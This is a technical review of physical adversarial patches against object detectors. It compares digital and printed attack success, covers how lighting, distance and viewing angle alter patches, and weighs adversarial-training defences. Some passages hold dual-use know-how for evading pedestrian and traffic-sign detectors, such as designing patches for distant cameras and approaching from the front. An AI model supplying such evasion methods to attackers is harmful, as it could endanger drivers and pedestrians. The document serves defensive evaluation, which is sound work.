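There is good evidence that printing usually weakens attacks on standard detectors. In APRICOT, patches made for Faster R-CNN produced the intended false object 50% of the time digitally and 17% of the time when printed. For patches made for and tested on RetinaNet, the rate fell from 39% to 3%. Individual results can differ from the average, though. In one of the printed tests in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, the detector's confidence averaged 0.88 but was 0.99 for a stop sign and 0.58 for a cup.

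Some attacks did better in print. Patches made for the detector SSD caused Faster R-CNN to detect the intended object 8% of the time digitally and 14% in print. For patches made for Faster R-CNN itself, the rate rose from 7% to 15% when they filled less than a tenth of the picture. Each figure is based on only 20 patches and the scenes differed, so these may not be real increases. Attackers are also getting better at preparing patches for print. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its patches keep high success rates after printing, including in real scenes.

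All this evidence comes from detectors without adversarial training. An adversarially trained detector may respond differently if the printed patch differs from the composites used in training. Suppose a pasted patch hides 60% of people from a standard detector and 10% from an adversarially trained one, while the printed patch hides 40% from the standard detector and 20% from the adversarially trained one. Printing would then have weakened the attack on the standard detector but doubled its success rate against the other. Whether this happens in practice is an open question. Ad-YOLO and PBCAT can't answer it because they provide pictures and videos without detection rates.

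Woo and Lee's aerial study provides a different test of the argument. Strips around the car were stronger than a roof patch digitally, but the roof patch was stronger in print. The printed roof patch measured about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, and each strip was 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide. The table gives the objectness that remained, as a share of its level without a patch, for an undefended YOLOv3 on overhead images of the same street.

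| Placement | Digital | Printed |
|---|---|---|
| Roof | 27% | 20–34% |
| Strips around the car | 14% | 43% and 75% |

The strips lost much of their effect in print, while the roof patch lost almost none on average. In the shade, it worked slightly better on one car than it had digitally. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car and on background cues such as shadows, which are hard to reproduce outdoors. A roof patch moves with the car. The roof patch was less consistent in a car park filmed from a drone, where between 21% and 75% of the objectness remained.

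The reversal depends partly on the measure. The roof patch was already slightly stronger by digital mAP, which fell to 5.98% with the roof patch and 7.46% with the strips. The printed tests had no benign control and compared average scores from separate recordings, whereas the digital test compared the same image with and without a patch. The caption of the printed results also cites an earlier study, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, so it isn't clear which of the printed data are new.

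A change in ranking doesn't by itself refute Li and colleagues' argument. The strongest printed attack on this street reduced objectness by about 80%, less than the 85.51% that the strips achieved digitally. A tester who tried both placements digitally would therefore have seen the worst case, but one who tried only the roof patch would have expected a 73% reduction and underestimated the printed attack.

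The study's results imply that a defender who trained only on the placement that most reduced objectness in digital tests would prepare the detector for strips, although the roof patch is the greater threat in print. Woo and Lee recommend including physically plausible placements in adversarial training, but they did not train a detector to test this. None of the studies discussed here trained a vehicle detector on rendered camouflage and then tested it on a real car with the camouflage printed or painted on.

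Printing can also change which defence performs best. In the clothing tests by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, Jedi had the highest digital AP50 against the jointly optimised pattern, at 17.2%. Jedi paints over regions with unusually random detail. When the pattern was printed, the detector with Jedi missed the wearer in 87.5% of frames and ranked fifth of nine, while the noise-trained detector moved from second to first. The researchers suggest that Jedi's digital result depended on unrealistic rendering. The order may also have changed because the digital tests measured AP50, while the printed tests measured the miss rate at a fixed confidence threshold.

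Another defence in the same test, LGS, smooths areas of sharp contrast. Against clothing made to fool the standard detector, its digital AP50 was 0.9%, which would normally rule it out, but when the clothing was printed, LGS missed the wearer in only 28.1% of frames. It missed the wearer in 78.9% of frames when the clothes were made to fool the noise-trained detector instead.

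## How the benefit changes with lighting, distance and viewing angle

The robustness gain can shrink under different lighting, distances or viewing angles for two reasons. The camera may no longer capture the pattern clearly enough to fool even the standard detector, in which case the smaller gain is harmless because the training has few errors left to prevent. Or the defence may fail, with the pattern still fooling the standard detector and now fooling the trained one too.

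### Fading attacks and failing defences

Suppose a tester measures the average precision (AP) of a standard detector and an adversarially trained one, each with a benign print and an adversarial print. The harm to a detector is the drop in its AP when the adversarial print replaces the benign one. The gain from adversarial training is the harm to the standard detector minus the harm to the trained one. The figures in this table are invented, and both detectors have the same AP with the benign print.

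| Condition | Benign print | Adversarial print, standard | Adversarial print, trained | Gain (points) | Share of harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 85 | 30 | 75 | 45 | 82% |
| Far away | 85 | 70 | 80 | 10 | 67% |
| Dim light | 85 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 18% |
| Very dim light | 45 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 67% |

Adversarial training raises the detector's score by 10 points both far away and in dim light. Far away, the patch lowers even the standard detector's score by only 15 points, so the trained detector scores 80, which is higher than in the reference condition. In dim light, the patch still lowers the standard detector's score by 55 points, and the training prevents less than a fifth of that drop.

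In very dim light, the scores under attack are again 30 and 40, but here both detectors also do badly with the benign print. The pattern therefore adds little harm, and adversarial training prevents most of it. Scores would improve with a better lamp but not with a better defence against patches. A tester can tell the two dim conditions apart only by photographing a benign print in the same light.

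A patch may also stop working only because it was optimised for other conditions. For example, a patch optimised for a camera two metres away may be useless at 30 metres, while one optimised for 30 metres might still work there. So before concluding that distance protects a detector, a tester needs to try patches optimised for that distance against both the standard and the adversarially trained detector.

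### Lighting

Hingun and colleagues changed REAP's relighting and its warp, one at a time, to measure how much the light on a patch matters. The table gives the mAP of two standard detectors under digital attack, averaged over 11 groups of signs. A lower mAP means a more harmful patch.

| How the program drew the patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF |
|---|---|---|
| Normal method (perspective warp, 20th and 80th percentiles) | 53.2% | 47.4% |
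| **Simpler geometry** | | |
| Affine warp | 51.1% | 47.2% |
| Move and scale only | 49.9% | 46.0% |
| **Different relighting** | | |
| 30th and 70th percentiles | 53.3% | 50.4% |
| 10th and 90th percentiles | 48.1% | 44.3% |
| 5th and 95th percentiles | 47.4% | 41.7% |
| No relighting | 39.3% | 30.6% |

Hingun and colleagues report that removing the relighting caused a drop of 17 points for YOLOF and 15 for Faster R-CNN, although their detailed results for Faster R-CNN show a drop of only 14. Simplifying the geometry caused a drop of at most 3.3 points. The effect of removing the relighting also varied greatly between signs. YOLOF's mAP fell from 52.3% to 12.7% on medium-sized rectangular signs, but only from 63.2% to 56.0% on upside-down triangles.

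The last row doesn't correspond to any real lighting, since a print on a dull sign would look dull too. It shows how misleading a test can be when it ignores lighting. The rows with different percentiles are more relevant to real scenes. Setting the percentiles further apart gives the patch more contrast, and both detectors do worse as contrast increases. Patches made for standard detectors are therefore probably less effective when haze or shade reduces contrast.

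Neither detector in this experiment had adversarial training, and an adversarially trained one might respond differently. PBCAT trains on patches that change each pixel by at most 0.25 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. On a shaded shirt whose pixels run from 0.10 to 0.35, a real print can't exceed that limit. In full sun, the same print could change some pixels two or three times as much, more than any patch in training. PBCAT might therefore protect people better in the shade than in the sun, but its published results aren't broken down by lighting.

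In REAP's only colour result for adversarially trained detectors, attackers gained almost nothing by adding random colour changes when optimising their patches. But the experiment did not change the lighting in the test photographs, so it can't show whether these detectors do worse in some kinds of light.

Zheng and colleagues tested defences on 540 frames of 30 printed patches, photographed with an iPhone 16 Pro at five light levels, at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, and at angles from −90 to 90 degrees. All the defences, including Ad-YOLO, find or suppress the patch, so the trial has no results for a detector trained to recognise people despite their patches.

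In brighter light, the attacks weakened and the defences did better. REAP found that more contrast made patches more harmful, but the two results may not conflict, because brighter light doesn't always give a print more contrast. A phone adjusts its exposure to the scene, and a strong lamp can put glare on the paper. Dim light also makes pictures noisy and people harder to detect, whether or not they are wearing a patch. The AP on patched frames combines all these effects.

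The trial was also too small to cover every combination of conditions. Five light levels, three distances and six 30-degree ranges of angle make 90 combinations, which would take 2,700 frames for 30 patches. The trial had a fifth as many, so an apparent effect of light could partly come from differences in distance or angle.

A trend that Zheng and colleagues saw with one phone may also differ on another, because a patch's effect varied so much between devices in Wei and colleagues' tests.

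Coloured light changes the hues of a print, and digital tests suggest that hue can considerably affect how well a patch works. Shrestha and colleagues optimised patches for aerial images using several sets of colours, and subtracted the effect of a control patch of the same size from each success rate. Among sets with the same number of colours, lightness and vividness but different hues, the net success rate ranged from 3.5% to 13.6%.

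Restricting a patch to colours that a printer can produce didn't always weaken it. Over three runs, the restriction made the attack stronger against three of six segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image, and weaker against two of four detectors. On one segmentation network, the restricted patch gained 12 points. None of these networks had adversarial training. The results suggest that a street lamp's orange light could strengthen some patches and weaken others, so an adversarially trained detector needs testing under real lamps of several colours.

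The printed test by Shrestha and colleagues can't confirm the digital results. It detected no effect, but it also couldn't rule out a success rate of up to 13.3%, a range that includes the 12.1% predicted in simulation.

### Distance

The width of an object in a picture is

$$w=\frac{fW}{Z},$$

where $W$ is its real width, $Z$ is its distance from the camera and $f$ is the focal length measured in pixels. For a camera with a focal length of 1,500 pixels, a 10-inch patch on a 36-inch stop sign has these widths:

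| Distance | Width of the patch | Width of the sign | Most light–dark stripe pairs across the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 38 pixels | 137 pixels | 19 |
| 30 m | 13 pixels | 46 pixels | 6 |
| 60 m | 6 pixels | 23 pixels | 3 |

The last column is based on a camera needing at least two pixels to show one light stripe and one dark one. Any finer pattern blurs into an even colour, so at 60 metres the patch is little more than a few coloured blobs, and its effect should approach that of a benign print of the same average colour. The sign loses detail too, but a red octagon 23 pixels wide keeps its colour and most of its outline, so the attack tends to fade before the sign becomes unrecognisable.

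The focal length in this calculation has to match the image the detector receives. If the software shrinks each photograph to a third of its width before detection, the focal length falls from 1,500 to 500 pixels. A patch 10 metres away is then 13 pixels wide, the same as a patch 30 metres away in the full-size photograph.

Attackers can plan for this loss. Shrestha and colleagues calculate how many pixels of the patch's design fall side by side within one pixel of the photograph:

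$$\rho=\frac{Rg}{s}.$$

The ratio $\rho = Rg/s$ is the number of design pixels that fit across one pixel of the photograph, where $R$ is the number of pixels across the design, $s$ is the width of the printed patch, and $g$ is the width of ground that one photograph pixel covers. For a 256-pixel design printed 2 metres wide, with 5.6 cm of ground per pixel, $\rho$ is about 7.2. Blurring the patch to match this ratio before pasting it into an image makes the optimiser work with the coarse shapes a distant camera can record. A patch made this way should lose less of its effect with distance than one that relies on fine texture.

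Adversarially trained detectors may be especially vulnerable to coarse patterns. In the digital traffic-light tests by Metzen and colleagues, smooth patterns did the most harm to most of the trained detectors. If the same holds for patches on objects, moving the patch away from the camera would remove the fine patterns that a trained detector resists and leave the coarse ones it handles worst. The attack would then weaken more slowly with distance against the trained detector than against the standard one. Nobody tested this in the studies discussed here.

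Against detectors without adversarial training, printed patches became less effective as distance increased, as expected, at least over short distances. In the trial by Zheng and colleagues, person AP rose from 60% to 85% as the distance increased to 9 metres.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* covers even shorter distances, in a test of an attack called TriPatch. Volunteers wore 24 cm prints at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera. The attack was stronger at 1 to 1.5 metres than at 0.5 metres. This is consistent with the pixel calculation, because with the focal length used above, such a print is still 240 pixels wide at 1.5 metres and has lost almost no detail. At 0.5 metres, the image may show only part of the person, at a scale that the optimisation did not cover. The test provides little evidence about surveillance cameras, which are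 usually several metres away.

### Viewing angle

When a flat patch turns away from the camera, its width shrinks in proportion to the cosine of the angle while its height stays about the same. At 60 degrees the width halves, so the patch in the table above would measure 19 by 38 pixels at 10 metres. At 75 degrees it would be 10 pixels wide.

Viewing the object at an angle should weaken a patch attack on a person more than one on a traffic sign. A sign is flat and narrows along with the patch, so the patch covers the same share of it at every angle. The patch can keep much of its effect as long as the camera still records its main shapes. When a person turns sideways, a patch on the chest narrows and then disappears around the side of the body, while the head, arms and legs remain visible.

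In tests on people, Zheng and colleagues found that the defences did worst within 30 degrees of the front, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. A patch on the chest is also most visible from the front. TriPatch, too, worked best from straight ahead and less well at 30 degrees to either side, but that test did not include an adversarially trained detector.

A test that averages over all angles can therefore make a defence look better than it is. Suppose a trained detector finds 95% of people at angles where the patch is barely visible and 50% of people seen from the front. If a third of the photographs show people from the front, the average is 80%, even though an attacker who walks straight towards the camera has a 50% chance of being missed.

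### One fixed patch seen from many viewpoints

AdvScene, the method of Yuan and Zhang, places one fixed patch in a 3D reconstruction of a real scene and moves a virtual camera around it:

1. A person photographs the scene from many positions, and a program turns the photographs into a cloud of small coloured, partly transparent blobs. The program can render this cloud from new viewpoints.
2. An existing attack optimises a patch for one chosen photograph, the anchor view.
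3. The program recolours the blobs on the object's surface and adds new ones to hold the patch's fine detail. It keeps the new blobs close to a plane fitted to the surface, so that the patch doesn't float in front of the object, and penalises changes to the rest of the scene.
4. The virtual camera moves, and the model under attack processes each new picture.

The result is the patch's operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions $\theta$ in which it succeeds:

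$$\mathcal{E}=\{\theta : S(\theta)=1\}.$$

$S(\theta)$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. The condition $\theta$ includes the camera's position, direction and zoom, but not the lighting.

The printed patches that Yuan and Zhang photographed to check their reconstructions were meant to make an image classifier, without adversarial training, report a chosen label. They succeeded at these rates:

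| Distance, printed patches | Under 15° | 15° to 45° | Over 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% | – |

The attack succeeds less often beyond 3 metres, as expected from the pixel calculation. But the effect of angle depends on the distance. Close up, the success rate falls almost to zero beyond 45 degrees, while between 1 and 3 metres it is highest at those angles. Testing different angles at only one distance could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion. Differences between the seven objects may explain part of this pattern, since they may not appear equally often in each group of photographs.

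Yuan and Zhang then attacked two object detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, in reconstructions of 59 scenes with a single main object and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs. For each scene, they varied nine camera settings through 91 values each and rendered every value three times with different noise, for a total of 2,457 views. They measured how many more detections failed with the patch than without it.

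The patches became less effective as the camera moved away from the anchor view. Rolling the camera about its line of sight mattered least, because the patch keeps its size and shape. In the driving scenes, the effect depended on which way the camera moved. A roadside sign is on one side of the car, so moving the camera one way gives a more slanted view of the sign and moving it the other way gives a more frontal one. Larger patches worked better, but they were also less effective at unfavourable distances and angles.

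The two detectors had different envelopes for the same views. An adversarially trained detector may differ from its standard version in the same way, so the gain at the anchor view may be a poor guide to the gain elsewhere. For example, a patch optimised against the trained detector might succeed only within a few degrees of its anchor view, while one optimised against the standard detector works across a wide range. A test at the anchor view alone would then find almost no gain, even though training had greatly reduced the range of views at which an attack can succeed. In other cases, the same test could overstate the gain at other views. Yuan and Zhang describe no adversarially trained detector in these experiments, so the comparison remains to be done.

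### What is known about trained detectors

There is only indirect evidence on how lighting, distance and viewing angle affect the benefit of adversarial training. Studies of adversarially trained detectors mostly report averages over many conditions, and the studies that report results for each condition mostly use models without adversarial training.

| Condition | Results for adversarially trained detectors | What can be inferred from other models |
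|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Digital: REAP's mix of street lighting, reported as an average; colour changes only in the attacker's optimisation | Patches harm more at high contrast (digital) and less in bright light (printed) |
| Distance | Digital: REAP's mix of near and far signs, reported as an average | Most attacks fade beyond a few metres (printed) |
| Angle | Digital: REAP's mix of angles, reported as an average. Printed: clothing on people turning in a circle, with one miss rate for the whole turn | Patches on people work best from the front; results for flat objects vary with distance (printed) |

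The printed clothing in the table comes from Zhang, Hu and colleagues, who trained their detector on faint noise instead of patches. PBCAT's videos include indoor and outdoor scenes, but there are no counts, so we can't tell from them whether the lighting made a difference.

Results for patches of different sizes can't substitute for results at different distances, because a larger patch covers more of the sign, while a nearer camera enlarges both the patch and the sign in the image.

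REAP could supply much of the missing digital evidence without new photographs. A tester could use the lighting values and keypoints stored for each sign to group the signs by contrast, size in pixels and slant, then calculate the gain for each group.

The slant is easiest to estimate for round signs, of which REAP-S has 7,971. A round sign turned 60 degrees away from the camera looks like an ellipse half as wide as it is tall. So the ratio of the two axes gives the approximate angle, although lens distortion and errors in marking the outline make this estimate unreliable for small signs.

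Such an analysis would have the same limits as the composites, and it might overstate the harm from distant patches because REAP doesn't model camera blur. A test with printed patches could then focus on the conditions in which the training appeared to prevent the smallest share of the harm.

### Widening the training conditions

If a defence fails in dim light or at steep angles because the training composites lacked those conditions, the obvious remedy is to add them. The composites could, for example, cover a wider range than PBCAT's simplified ones, with steep angles, low and high contrast, coloured light, and the blur of a distant view.

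Training on patches can only fix failures caused by unfamiliar patches. If the object is too dark or too small to recognise, more of this training won't help the detector find it.

The defender can widen the range of conditions either by drawing a single condition $t$ for each photograph and optimising the patch for it, or by optimising a patch to work on average across many conditions, as a printed patch must. The first method gives the stronger training attack, because each patch has to succeed in only one condition. It also takes less computation, because 25 gradient steps need only 25 passes through the network for each photograph. Averaging over eight random conditions at each step, as Yuan and Zhang do when they optimise their patches, would need 200.

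Training on a wide range of conditions leaves fewer examples of each one, even with the method that needs less computation. If each of COCO's 118,287 training photographs received one of 60 combinations of light, distance and angle, each combination would appear in about 1,970 photographs per pass. Many of those photographs would contain faded patches, from which the detector learns little about resisting strong ones. Protection in ordinary conditions could therefore weaken unless the defender trains for longer or samples the harder conditions more often.

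Randomly relighting only the patch can also make it look out of place, for example when a bright patch appears on a person in deep shade. The detector may learn to recognise patches by this mismatch, which a real print wouldn't have because it would be in the same shade as the person. Matching the patch to its scene first and then darkening, tinting or blurring the whole composite is safer. Even then, darkening a daylight photograph misses some effects of a real dark street, such as camera noise and headlight glare.

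Experiments on attacks suggest which conditions matter, but not how a detector would respond to training on them. Yuan and Zhang optimised patches with different ranges of random changes and tested them on classifiers in their reconstructed scenes. Patches optimised without random changes worked almost nowhere except near the anchor view. A strong range of changes helped a great deal, but a very strong range gave no consistent further improvement. Most of the benefit came from changes in geometry, and patches optimised only for blur or only for low camera resolution succeeded almost nowhere.

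This result doesn't necessarily contradict REAP's, in which lighting mattered more than geometry, because the experiments changed different things. Hingun and colleagues simplified the warp without moving the camera, so the patch stayed in almost the same place on the sign. Yuan and Zhang moved the camera and kept the lighting fixed. Neither result justifies leaving lighting or geometry out of the training.

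To find out whether training on a wider range of conditions is worthwhile, a defender could train two detectors that differ only in that range and test each with patches optimised against it. In the invented example, the training prevented 82% of the harm in the reference condition and 18% in dim light. If a wider range raised the dim-light figure to 60% but lowered the reference figure to 70%, it would suit a camera that works day and night, but the narrower range would be better for a camera in a brightly lit shop.
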